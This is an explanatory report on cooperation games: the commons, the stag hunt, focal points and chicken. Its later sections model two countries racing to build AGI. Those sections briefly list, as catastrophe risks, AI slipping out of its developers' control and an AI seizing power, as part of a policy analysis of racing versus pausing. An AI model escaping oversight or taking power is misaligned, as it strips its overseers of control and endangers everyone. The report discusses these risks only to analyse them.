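A charge of 48 per animal brings five herders back to the best total, but it can leave them worse off. Each grazes 12 animals worth 60 each, pays 48 per animal, and keeps 144, compared with 400 when grazing was free. The collector receives 2,880 in all, so the herders have good reason to oppose the charge unless they get the money back. If the collector returns it in equal shares, each herder expects to recover a fifth of her own payment and treats the charge as a fifth smaller. The charge would then have to be 60 to have the same effect, and each herder would end up with 720.

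A quota of 12 animals per herder also gives each of them 720, without any payments. It needs inspectors, because a herder who keeps 36 while the others keep to 12 would get 1,296. Quotas and charges also have different effects when conditions change unexpectedly. Suppose that in a wet year each animal is worth 20 more, which raises the best total to 70 animals. Under the charge of 48, the herders would graze about 77 and produce 4,856, close to the maximum of 4,900. The quota would hold them at 60 and produce 4,800. But a quota is safer near a threshold. If the roots die once more than 75 animals graze, the herd of about 77 under the charge would destroy the pasture.

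A fixed quota is wasteful if one herder could make better use of another's share, and letting them trade solves this. According to Karpoff, tradable quotas for Pacific halibut and tradable permits for sulphur dioxide in the United States brought substantial gains over open access or detailed regulation. Under weaker limits, users still compete to take the resource before others do. In 1976 the United States set up a fishing zone that extended 200 miles from its coast, and supporters expected fish stocks to recover once foreign fleets had less access. Overfishing continued because most of the fisheries remained open to any American boat. Licences that cap the number of boats work better, though their owners can still spend too much trying to reach the fish first.

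Private ownership removes the need to count animals. If the five herders split the pasture into equal plots, each extra animal reduces only its owner's grass, so each owner chooses 12 animals and earns 720. Each gains 320 over free grazing, so dividing the land is worthwhile only if a herder's share of the fencing and legal costs is less than that. Karpoff, who favours this remedy, draws on the economist Harold Demsetz's idea that communities tend to create private rights when the losses from sharing exceed the cost of defining and enforcing them. This could explain why people fence good land near a town and leave a mountain open. Private ownership of plots offers little help with fish that move across boundaries.

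Privatising a commons also requires deciding who will own it. Giving the whole pasture to one of the five would raise its yield to 3,600 but leave the other four with nothing. In a paper for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, Margaret McKean worried that governments were privatising resources without settling who should receive the rights, which rights to transfer, and whether the resource could be divided. The enclosure of English open fields between 1750 and 1850 is one example of how privatisation can harm small owners. Elaine Tan, an economic historian, argues that small owners could have their cows served by a bull cheaply under the open-field system, but that after enclosure they struggled to find a bull and could not afford their own, so many gave up keeping cows.

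Ownership doesn't always protect a slow-growing resource either. If a stock of whales grows by 2% a year and money in the bank grows by 5%, an owner who cares only about profit may do best to catch all the whales now and bank the proceeds.

### Bargaining and the number of herders

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that people can often settle such conflicts by bargaining. If rights are clear and negotiation costs nothing, they will reach the outcome with the highest total value, whoever holds the rights at the start. Two herders who may both graze freely earn 1,600 each, so they have reason to agree on 30 animals apiece and earn 1,800 each. If one of them owned the pasture, she would graze 60 animals and keep all 3,600. Either way, 60 animals graze, and the rights determine only who gets the money.

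Coase stressed that negotiation has costs, and these rise with the number of herders. With more herders, there are more people to find, more claims to check and more chances for someone to exaggerate what she would give up. The agreement also becomes harder to keep. The table compares what each herder earns with no agreement, with an equal share of the best herd, and by breaking the agreement while everyone else keeps it. The last column applies the earlier grim trigger formula, (T − R) / (T − P), to herders who meet every season.

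| Herders | No agreement (P) | Agreement (R) | Breaking it alone (T) | Lowest discount factor that sustains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,600 | 1,800 | 2,025 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 400 | 720 | 1,296 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 119 | 360 | 1,089 | 0.75 |

Cheating on the contract raises a herder's income by an eighth when there are two herders and triples it when there are ten. A court that enforces the contract can remove the incentive to cheat, but only for herders who have signed.

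Refusing to sign can therefore be the most profitable choice. When one of two herders refuses, there is no agreement left to exploit. When one of five refuses and the other four go ahead with 12 animals each, she earns 1,296 and each of them earns 432, barely more than the 400 they would get with no agreement. They could afford to pay her the 576 she would lose by joining. But all five have the same reason to hold out for that payment, and giving each of them 1,296 would take 6,480, while the pasture yields at most 3,600. Open access makes an agreement even harder to sustain, because raising the value of each animal back to 60 attracts new herders.

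## Coordination: when cooperation is stable but hard to reach

In 1755 the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau described a group of hunters waiting for a deer. They can catch it only if every man stays at his post, but one who sees a hare run past may chase it and let the deer escape. A share of the deer is worth more than a hare, so a hunter who trusts the others to stay has no reason to leave. If he doubts them, he may take the hare rather than risk getting nothing. The game called the stag hunt takes its name from this story. Its players have no wish to cheat one another, unlike the herders who break an agreement to graze less.

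Suppose Ann and Bob get 4 each if both wait for the deer. A hunter who waits alone gets nothing, and one who chases hares alone gets 3. If both chase hares, they get in each other's way and get only 2 each. So R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. Each hunter's best reply is to do what the other does.

### How sure a cooperator has to be

Let p be the chance, in Ann's view, that Bob will wait for the deer. She can expect 4p from waiting and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p from chasing hares. Waiting is at least as good when 4p ≥ 2 + p, so she has to think there is at least a 2/3 chance that Bob will wait. For any stag hunt, the condition is

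pR + (1 − p)S ≥ pT + (1 − p)P,

which rearranges to

p ≥ (P − S) / (R − S + P − T).

Compared with defecting, Ann loses P − S by cooperating with a defector and gains R − T by cooperating with a cooperator. The denominator is the sum of this loss and gain. Here the loss is twice the gain, so she needs odds of two to one that Bob will cooperate. This qualifies Oye's point that only the order of the payoffs matters in a single round, because their size also matters when players are unsure whether the other will cooperate.

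*Co-ordinated contributions*, part of a study of shared resources for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, gives an easier case. Two fishermen each decide whether to send out one boat or two. Each gets 8 if both send one and 2 if both send two. If they choose differently, the one with two boats gets 6 and the other gets 1. Compared with sending two boats, sending one gains a fisherman 2 if the other also sends one and loses him 1 if the other sends two, so he should send one if he sees at least a 1/3 chance that the other will.

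Neither fisherman needs to be certain that the other will hold back, but knowing that the other would prefer to is not enough. As FAO points out, each may expect the other to mistrust him and send two boats, which gives him a reason to send two himself.

Game theorists have looked for a way to predict which equilibrium players will reach. In a 1988 book, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten compared two criteria. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. In a symmetric game with two players and two choices, it is risk-dominant if each player's part in it is the better choice for someone who thinks the other player is equally likely to do either. Waiting for the deer is payoff-dominant, but chasing hares is risk-dominant, because at even odds Ann can expect 2.5 from hares and 2 from the deer. For the fishermen, holding back is payoff-dominant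 and also risk-dominant, because at even odds each can expect 4.5 from one boat and 4 from two.

Harsanyi and Selten put payoff dominance first when it conflicts with risk dominance, arguing that rational players would not settle for an equilibrium they all liked less, though Harsanyi later changed his mind.

### Why large groups fail

Now suppose that it takes ten hunters to catch the deer and that the payoffs are otherwise the same. If each of the other nine has a 95% chance of waiting, the chance that they all wait is only about 63%, which is below the 2/3 Ann needs for waiting to be worthwhile. She should chase hares, even though she trusts each of the others almost completely.

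| Hunters | How likely each of the others must be to wait |
|---|---|
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 82% |
| 5 | 90% |
| 10 | 96% |
| 20 | 98% |

These figures are for hunters who decide independently. If a rumour would send either all of them or none of them after hares, a larger group adds little risk.

In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), van Huyck, Battalio and Beil tested a stag hunt with seven levels of effort. In each round, every player chose a whole number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. In a version that Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, used later, a player earned this many dollars:

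0.20 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number).

In Weber's version of the game, each player earns 90 cents if everyone chooses 7 and 30 cents if everyone chooses 1. A player who chooses 7 while another chooses 1 loses 30 cents. The original game paid 40 cents more in every case. The group's result depends on the lowest effort anyone chooses, as under the weakest-link rule, and any of the seven choices is an equilibrium if everyone makes it.

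Van Huyck and colleagues tested seven groups of 14 to 16 people, and in all of them the lowest choice was 1 in every round after the third. Of the 14 pairs who kept the same partner, 12 reached a lowest choice of 7. Weber combined these results with those of later studies. The table shows the share of groups whose lowest choice in the fifth round was 7 or 1.

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
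|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

The belief threshold helps explain this pattern. If a player expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 instead of 1 earns her 60 cents more if everyone else chooses 7 and 60 cents less if anyone doesn't. She therefore needs to believe there is at least a 50% chance that everyone else will choose 7. In a pair, this means her partner must be at least 50% likely to choose 7, while in a group of 15, each of the other 14 players must be about 95% likely to do so. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, also attributed the results to uncertainty about what others will do, and argued that the usual refinements of Nash equilibrium cannot explain them.

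Talking helps small groups, but Weber cites two studies in which large groups still struggled to coordinate after communicating. Other researchers improved the results of groups of seven or eight by changing the incentives.

Weber had two students play the first several rounds, then added others on a schedule that everyone knew, until all 12 were playing. In some sessions, everyone knew that the newcomers had seen the lowest choice in every earlier round. In others, the newcomers had waited in a separate room. The lowest choice never rose above 1 in groups that started with 12 players or in groups with uninformed newcomers. Several of the groups with informed newcomers did better, and some coordinated on 7. A newcomer who has watched the others choose 7 expects them to do it again, and they know that she expects it. This may be one reason why large firms can coordinate when large groups in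 the laboratory cannot, since most firms start small.

### Focal points

People who can't talk to each other may still coordinate if one option stands out to all of them. Schelling called such an option a focal point in *The Strategy of Conflict*. In an interview published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond in 2005, he recalled losing his two travelling companions in a city. The three then spent an afternoon separately working out where to meet if it happened again, and all chose the main post office. Every city had exactly one, any police officer could direct them to it, and they could get there by public transport.

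Schelling also asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had made no plan. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. His respondents lived in New Haven, Connecticut, and trains from there to New York arrived at Grand Central. Visitors arriving by plane might have chosen somewhere else, because focal points depend on shared experience.

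A stag hunt can have two competing focal points: the outcome that is best for everyone and whatever the group did last time. In a group with a record of success, like Weber's growing groups, these are the same. In a group that has failed before, they differ, and members have to believe that the others will break with the past in order to cooperate.

### Schelling's curves and the tipping point

In his 1973 paper on hockey helmets, Schelling analysed larger groups by drawing two curves. One shows what a person gets by cooperating and the other what she gets by defecting, for each number of others who cooperate. In one of his examples, people choose whether to carry a visible weapon, and a person may want to carry one only if most others do.

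Suppose Ann lives in a town of 21 people, and x of the other 20 are unarmed. Her payoff is x if she is armed and 2x − 10 if she is not.

| Others who are unarmed | Ann is unarmed | Ann is armed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 20 | 15 |
| 20 | 30 | 20 |

The game has two equilibria. Each resident gets 0 if everyone is armed and 30 if everyone is unarmed. The curves cross at 10 unarmed residents, which is the tipping point. If 11 residents put their guns away, each of the others does better by following them, and soon all 21 are unarmed. If only nine do, each of them does better by rearming.

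A smaller group can still gain by disarming. Schelling used k for the size of the smallest group whose members gain by cooperating even if nobody else does. If seven residents disarm, each has six unarmed neighbours and gets 2, which is better than the 0 they get when everyone is armed. If only six disarm, they break even, so k is 7. But any of the seven could get 6 by rearming, so they need an enforceable agreement. A group of 12 or more needs no such agreement, because no member gains by leaving it.

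The same payoffs produce different games in towns of different sizes.

| Residents | Payoff if everyone is armed | Payoff if everyone is unarmed | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | −2 | Deadlock |
| 9 | 0 | 6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 21 | 0 | 30 | Stag hunt |

In the town of nine, at most eight others can be unarmed, which is below the tipping point, so Ann always does better with a gun. Schelling therefore described the many-person prisoner's dilemma as a "truncated dual equilibrium", meaning a stag hunt with too few people to reach the tipping point. This description applies only when payoffs depend on the number of cooperators. If they depend on the proportion, adding people doesn't bring the tipping point within reach.

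In the four-person contribution game, k is three. If only two people give their 20 tokens, they get 16 each, which is less than the 20 they would have if nobody gave. If three give, they get 24 each. The fourth player then does better by keeping her tokens than by giving them, unless the other three will give only if she does.

Whether k grows with the population depends on the problem. If shipowners share the cost of a lighthouse, they need the same number of contributors however many other ships use the light. But if they limit their whaling, enough other owners whaling without limits can cancel out the benefit, no matter how many hold back.

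People also differ in how many others they need to see cooperating. Suppose one of ten residents will disarm unprompted, another will do so once one person has, a third once two have, and so on. All ten then disarm, one after another. If the second resident needs to see two people disarm instead of one, only the first disarms, even though the other nine are the same as before. A town's behaviour can therefore be a poor guide to what its residents want. The sociologist Mark Granovetter later made this point about riots.

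### Which game hockey players were in

The helmet example is hard to classify. According to the Taipei Times (2005), players skated without helmets when they could choose, but almost always favoured a helmet rule in secret ballots. They would vote this way in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because in both they prefer joint cooperation to joint defection.

The *Newsweek* article that Schelling quotes gives reasons for not wearing a helmet that point to different games. Many players thought that a helmet would make them play less well. If that holds however many others wear one, and each player cares more about the lost advantage than about his own safety, the players are in a prisoner's dilemma. Others feared that opponents would make fun of them. The mockery stops once most players wear helmets, which makes the situation a stag hunt. The league needs a permanent helmet rule in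 the prisoner's dilemma, but in the stag hunt it could drop the rule once everyone was used to helmets.

Good intentions are not enough in either game. After seeing his teammate Teddy Green's head injury, Don Awrey said he would start wearing a helmet whatever anyone said, but Schelling notes that people who watched the team on television knew he didn't. A rule can also change what others think of a player who wears a helmet. Players may see someone who chooses to wear one as cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball batter is timid for wearing a compulsory one.

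### Chicken and the advantage of recklessness

In the contest that gave chicken its name, two drivers head straight for each other, and the first to swerve loses. Swerving is cooperating, and driving straight is defecting. Suppose T = 4, R = 3, S = 1 and P = −6. Each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does. The formula for p gives 7/8, but here defecting pays above that point, so Ann should drive straight only if she thinks the probability that Bob will swerve is more than 7/8.

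Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves. In another equilibrium, each swerves with probability 7/8, so they crash in one contest out of 64.

Ann can win by making herself unable to swerve. If Bob sees her throw her steering wheel out of the window, he gets 1 by swerving and −6 by driving straight, so he swerves. Schelling made commitments of this kind a central theme of *The Strategy of Conflict*. Such a commitment works only if the other player sees it in time and has not already made one.

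A government can't easily convince a rival that it would deliberately start a nuclear war that would destroy both countries. But it can take steps that make war more likely, such as sending warships into a disputed strait. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance, and it is the basis of brinkmanship.

Suppose standing firm brings a chance r of a crash, and otherwise makes the other driver swerve. Ann can expect 4(1 − r) − 6r = 4 − 10r from standing firm and 1 from swerving, so she will accept a risk of up to 30%. In general, the limit is

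(T − S) / (T − P).

If Bob minds a crash less, so that P is −2 for him, his limit is 50%. When both know these limits, Ann gives way at once, because Bob can raise the risk beyond what she will accept. The player who fears disaster less has the advantage, so both have a reason to look reckless. When neither knows the other's limit, each may keep raising the risk to find out, and they may crash before either gives way.

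Larger groups face a similar problem when a job needs only some of their members. FAO suggests drawing lots or taking turns to decide who does it. Without such an arrangement, members who don't need the others' help may take control. On the Thambesi irrigation system in Nepal, farmers near the head of the canal can maintain the main works by themselves, so farmers at the far end have little bargaining power.

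### Isolation and assurance

*Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (Sen, 1967), which discusses how much a society should save for the future, separated two problems that can look the same. *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (Hammond, 2008) explains that they differ only in which choice is best for each person when everyone else cooperates. In the isolation paradox, a many-person prisoner's dilemma, each person does better by defecting even if everyone else cooperates. In the assurance problem, a strict form of stag hunt, each does better by cooperating if everyone else does, and by defecting otherwise.

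In both problems, everybody may defect while wishing that everybody would cooperate. To tell the problems apart, an observer has to find out what people would do if they were certain that everyone else would cooperate. The Zurich experiment on conditional cooperation came close to testing this.

### Remedies for a stag hunt

A player in a stag hunt may need only a better reason to trust the others. Promises can help, but the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out that a player has reason to make one even if she doesn't intend to keep it. If Ann chases hares, she gets 3 if Bob waits for the deer and 2 if he doesn't, so she wants him to wait whatever she plans to do. She would therefore promise to wait even if she intended to leave, and her promise gives him little reason to trust her. Inspection avoids this problem because if Bob can see Ann at her post, he has enough reason to stay at his,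 and nobody has to punish anyone.

Ann can also commit first and let Bob see that she has. He then gets 4 by joining her and 3 by leaving, so he joins. FAO concludes that leadership of this kind makes cooperation certain in a two-player assurance game, as long as the leader knows what the follower wants. If Bob secretly prefers hares, Ann ends up with nothing.

Dividing the task into stages limits that danger. Suppose Ann and Bob split their project into four equal parts and can see each other's choice after each part. Ann cooperates in the first part and continues only if Bob has done the same. If he always defects, she gets 0 for the first part and 0.5 for each of the other three, or 1.5 in total. If she always defects against a partner who follows her own cautious plan, she gets 0.75 + 1.5 = 2.25. The belief threshold is then

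(2 − 1.5) / (4 − 1.5 + 2 − 2.25) = 0.22.

Cooperating is her better choice if Bob is at least 22% likely to cooperate, compared with 67% if they choose only once. Each part is still a stag hunt on its own, so cooperation can hold through the last part. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known end, by contrast, players expect defection in the last part and so have reason to defect in every earlier one.

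Another approach is to reduce the harm to a player whose partner defects. Econlib's *Thomas Schelling* quotes Schelling's comparison of the United States and the Soviet Union to two duellists. If both were sure of living long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would gain by shooting first or have much reason to fear that the other would. Schelling concluded that plans to prevent surprise attack should first protect weapons, not people. In the hunters' game, raising only S, from 0 to 1.5, lowers the belief threshold from 2/3 to 1/3.

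### Turning a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt

None of these remedies works by itself in a prisoner's dilemma played once. If Bob could see Ann cooperating, he would still defect. The remedy has to change the payoffs, but the change can be small. Bruns (2018), in *From Tragedy to Win-win*, notes that swapping each player's top two outcomes, T and R, can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and that then swapping the bottom two, P and S, can turn the stag hunt into a game with fully aligned interests.

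A penalty can have either effect, depending on who pays it and who receives it. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, for example, a court might fine a player 2.5 for defecting against a cooperator.

| Penalty | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| The offender pays the court | 2.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |
| The offender pays the other player | 2.5 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | Harmony |

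If the court keeps the money, Ann no longer wants to exploit Bob, but she still risks getting 0 if she cooperates, so she will do it only if she thinks there is at least a 2/3 chance that he will too. If the money goes to the victim, cooperating is her best choice whatever Bob does.

Repetition also produces a stag hunt when players are patient enough, as the comparison of grim trigger with permanent defection showed. With the usual payoffs, the belief formula gives the least confidence that Ann needs in Bob before she will choose grim trigger over permanent defection:

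(1 − δ) / (3δ − 1).

| Discount factor (δ) | Least chance that Bob plays grim trigger |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 27% |
| 0.8 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 6% |

If the discount factor is 0.5, the lowest that can sustain cooperation, Ann should cooperate only if she is certain that Bob will too. If it is 0.9, she should try cooperating even if she thinks he will probably defect. Players who are only just patient enough may therefore fail to cooperate, even though cooperation is possible under the folk theorem.

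The same information can have opposite effects in different games.

| | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma, played once | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob is sure Ann will cooperate | He cooperates | He defects | He defects |
| Bob is sure Ann will defect | He defects | He defects | He cooperates |
| Ann commits first and Bob sees it | Both cooperate | Both defect | Ann defects and Bob cooperates |

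Reassuring a rival therefore helps in a stag hunt but invites exploitation in chicken. Players in chicken need a rule about who gives way, such as a traffic light or an agreement to take turns.

Mistaking a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma, or the reverse, can do harm. A large enough fine on every defector produces cooperation in both games, but a group in a stag hunt may then pay for courts and inspectors it didn't need. Reassurance usually costs less, but in a prisoner's dilemma, anyone who relies on it gets the sucker's payoff.

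## Two AI developers: the payoffs that decide which game they play

Two countries competing to build advanced AI could be in any of the five games, depending on what they would gain by finishing first and how much danger their haste would add. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modelled this competition for RAND in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. The countries in their model want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the thinking that economies and armies now need people for. Each decides once, without knowing what the other will do. It can defect by racing, which means moving resources away from safety work to go faster, or cooperate by pacing itself, which means going no faster than safety work allows.

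Exactly one country gets to AGI first. First place is worth A. Second place is worth B, which is smaller but still positive, because the second country can use the technology too. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one races, the other still comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either races, both pay a cost c, which covers dangers such as losing control of the AI, new weapons of mass destruction or a war between great powers. The payoffs are

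R = 0.5A + 0.5B

T = (1 − x)A + xB − c

P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c

S = xA + (1 − x)B − c.

Subtracting one from another gives

T − R = (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c and P − S = (0.5 − x)(A − B).

The value of speed is (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is how much racing improves a country's chance of coming first, multiplied by the difference in payoff between first and second place. If the rival races, racing is the better reply, because both countries incur c either way. If the rival paces itself, racing is better only when the value of speed is greater than c. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c, and a stag hunt if c is larger.

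Suppose A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3. The value of speed is then 0.2 × 8 = 1.6.

| Shared cost | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 6.6 | 6 | 5 | 3.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| c = 3 | 4.6 | 6 | 3 | 1.4 | Stag hunt |

A cost much smaller than the prize can remove the temptation to race alone. First place is worth 8 more than second, but racing alone raises a country's chance of first place only from 50% to 70%, for an expected gain of 1.6.

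In the stag hunt, each country still has to trust the other. The belief formula from the previous section reduces here to the value of speed divided by c. With c = 3, a country should pace itself only if it thinks its rival is at least 53% likely to do the same. With c = 10, 16% is enough. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the countries would need ways to verify each other's conduct even when both would rather cooperate.

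These values of A, B, x and c are not estimates, and modest changes to them can alter the result. If x is 0.1, because speed matters more, the value of speed doubles to 3.2 and the game with c = 3 becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If B is 8, because second place is nearly as good as first, the value of speed falls to 0.4 and the game with c = 1 becomes a stag hunt.

### Choosing again each round

Countries can also change course before anyone builds AGI. In the repeated version of the model, each round ends without AGI with probability p. When that happens, the countries collect smaller returns from the AI they have so far and choose again.

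To see how this can help, ignore those smaller returns, keep c = 1, and suppose both countries play grim trigger. A country that starts to race has the advantage only if AGI arrives in that same round, in which case it expects 6.6. Otherwise its rival races too, and it expects 5. Pacing gives it 6, so racing doesn't pay if

6.6(1 − p) + 5p < 6,

which means that p must exceed 0.375. The agreement can hold if the countries think a breakthrough in the next round is less than 62.5% likely.

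The smaller returns make cooperation easier if the countries earn more by both pacing than by both racing, and harder if a lone racer earns a lot from its early products. The model keeps p the same however fast the countries go, although one reason to race is to reach AGI sooner. It also assumes that each country sees what the other did in one round before choosing in the next.

### If the second racer adds to the danger

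In the RAND model, c is the same whether one country races or both do. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that future work could change. This report extends the model below by assuming that each country loses more than c when both race, perhaps because two rushed programmes have two chances of a serious accident, or because neither country can risk stopping to fix a problem.

| Cost if one races | Cost if both race | T | R | P | S | Game |
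|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6.6 | 6 | 2 | 3.4 | Chicken |
| 3 | 6 | 4.6 | 6 | 0 | 1.4 | Harmony |

A country whose rival is already racing must now compare the value of speed, 1.6, with the danger it would add by racing too. That danger is 3 in both rows, so the country does better to pace itself. Two comparisons then determine the game.

| | Second racer adds less than 1.6 | Second racer adds more than 1.6 |
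|---|---|---|
| First racer costs less than 1.6 | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| First racer costs more than 1.6 | Stag hunt | Harmony |

The original model can't produce chicken or harmony with these prizes because it assumes that the second racer adds nothing. Abraham and colleagues call chicken unrealistic within their model, but changing that assumption alone is enough to produce it. In chicken, a believable public vow to win would make the rival give way instead of joining the race.

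### How likely a catastrophe has to be

The cost c combines how likely a catastrophe is with how bad it would be. Separating them shows how likely it has to be before racing alone stops paying. Suppose that if anyone builds the AI, it causes a catastrophe with probability q, which costs everyone |D|. Otherwise the winner gets W and the loser gets L. If nobody builds it, both get 0. A country that races alone expects

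T = (1 − q)W − q|D|,

which is less than 0 when

q > W / (W + |D|).

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%, and if the two are equal in size, it is 50%.

The table uses W = 10, L = −10 and D = −90. If both countries race, each has an even chance of winning.

| Chance of catastrophe | T | R | P | S | Game |
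|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 0 | −4.5 | −14 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | −10 | 0 | −18 | −26 | Stag hunt |

A deadlock is possible if losing is less bad than winning is good. With L = −4, two racing countries each expect a payoff of 3 if there is no catastrophe. When the chance of catastrophe is below about 3%, both would rather race than have nobody build the AI, so neither wants an agreement.

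If only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, the game becomes harmony only when racing is certain to cause one. Below that point, a country whose rival is racing does better to race too, because joining in does not make a catastrophe more likely. If the loser's system can also cause a catastrophe, the game can become harmony at a much lower level of risk. Suppose each racer's system has an independent chance q of causing one. With the payoffs in the table, each country would then pace itself whatever the other did once q passed about 11%.

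L does not appear in the threshold, because a country whose rival has stopped cannot lose to it. But in a stag hunt, L affects how confident a country must be that its rival will pace itself. At a 20% chance of catastrophe, a country with the payoffs in the table should pace itself if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do the same. If losing were twice as bad as a catastrophe, that figure would be 88%. Fear of losing can therefore cause a race even when neither country would want to race alone. The threshold also assumes that the rival's restraint lasts. If the rival might resume work in a year, racing now could prevent a later defeat, which adds to the value of winning.

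### When one state is ahead

Real rivals are seldom equal. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, preprint) models two states competing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, and lets one start ahead of the other. Each state either races or pauses. In the model, a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, which is a catastrophe for both states. Pausing removes that risk if the state wins, but lowers its odds of winning against a state that races.

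They find four regions, which they call worlds. In "preemption", the only stable outcome is a race. In "trust", joint racing and joint pausing are both stable, as in a stag hunt. In "subversion", the front-runner pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it. In "safe harmony", both pause. The table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all contest and expresses the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

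| Cost of catastrophe | Equal states | Front-runner with an 88% chance of winning if both pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 3 | Trust | Subversion |
| 6 | Trust | Safe harmony |
| 10 | Safe harmony | Safe harmony |

Two evenly matched states are certain to race if the cost is below about 1.6, and certain to pause only if it is above about 8.9. These limits fall to 0.8 and 2.2 if the states are twice as unsure what it takes to build superintelligence, because sprinting then improves their odds of winning less. A clear leader will pause at a lower cost, since it will probably win anyway. The laggard will pause only at a higher cost, because it will probably lose if both pause.

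The model assumes that one state still wins after a pause and that the pause makes the winning system perfectly safe. The second assumption favours pausing. If months of extra work only reduced the risk from 15% to 10%, states would have less reason to pause. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

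Roussel and colleagues argue that states are coming to see the cost as higher. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park later that year, and several governments set up AI safety institutes. These actions show that people are worried, but not how a government would weigh a catastrophe against losing to a rival. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a shorter account of the paper, treats whether the conditions for a moratorium hold today as a separate question.

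### The case for racing

Many people who favour racing accept that AGI could be catastrophic but argue that letting a rival have it first would be worse. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this case before criticising it. The case assumes that someone can build AGI soon, that whoever controls it will be able to dominate everyone else, that it matters greatly who that is, and that a rival is racing or soon will be.

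Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". That year, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk the technology poses.

Advocates have further arguments for speed. AGI could cure diseases and make people much richer, and people would go without these benefits for every year of delay. Safety researchers may need advanced systems to study, and may eventually use them to do the research, so slowing AI down could slow safety work as well. And if AI systems start to improve AI themselves, a lead of a few months could grow until nobody can catch up.

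The fear of losing makes the race a prisoner's dilemma, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. If the benefits of early AGI are large enough, the race is instead a deadlock, because each country would prefer both racing to both slowing down.

Others doubt that fear of disaster will restrain anyone. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that mutual destruction no longer deters states when they regard the loss of sovereignty as worse. Sarah Kreps goes further in Perry World House's collection of papers *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), arguing that faster development could make relations between states more stable.

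### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the advocates' payoffs and change them one at a time. They say that only how the payoffs rank matters.

| Argument | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| A race is more dangerous than advocates admit | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | On the border |
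| Cooperation brings further benefits | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |

They argue that AGI could cause a catastrophe in five largely unrelated ways. An AI could seize power, or a small group could use an obedient AI to do so. A rival could start a war to prevent either outcome. Societies could also break down under a series of smaller shocks, or hand over power to AI bit by bit because each firm and state would fall behind if it didn't. Making AI follow its users' intentions removes only the first danger. If each had an independent 3% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 14%, above the 10% threshold in the earlier example.

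They also dispute that speed helps safety research. If developers replace each generation of AI twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to study it. Much of their work is testing whether a system is dangerous, which achieves little if a developer in a race won't stop when tests show that it is. Laws and treaties also take time, however good the technology gets.

In the table, this danger lowers only P, so the temptation to race alone remains and the game does not change. But a country that races alone would run many of the same risks, so the danger should lower T too. If T fell below 3, the game would be a stag hunt even without the last two steps.

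The third row is based on doubts that a lead would last. A country might need to be far ahead of its rival to dominate it, and the rival could steal the leader's models or attack its data centres before the lead grew that large. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the leader might get far enough ahead, but it would also be more likely to lose control of the AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't claim that any of these arguments is conclusive.

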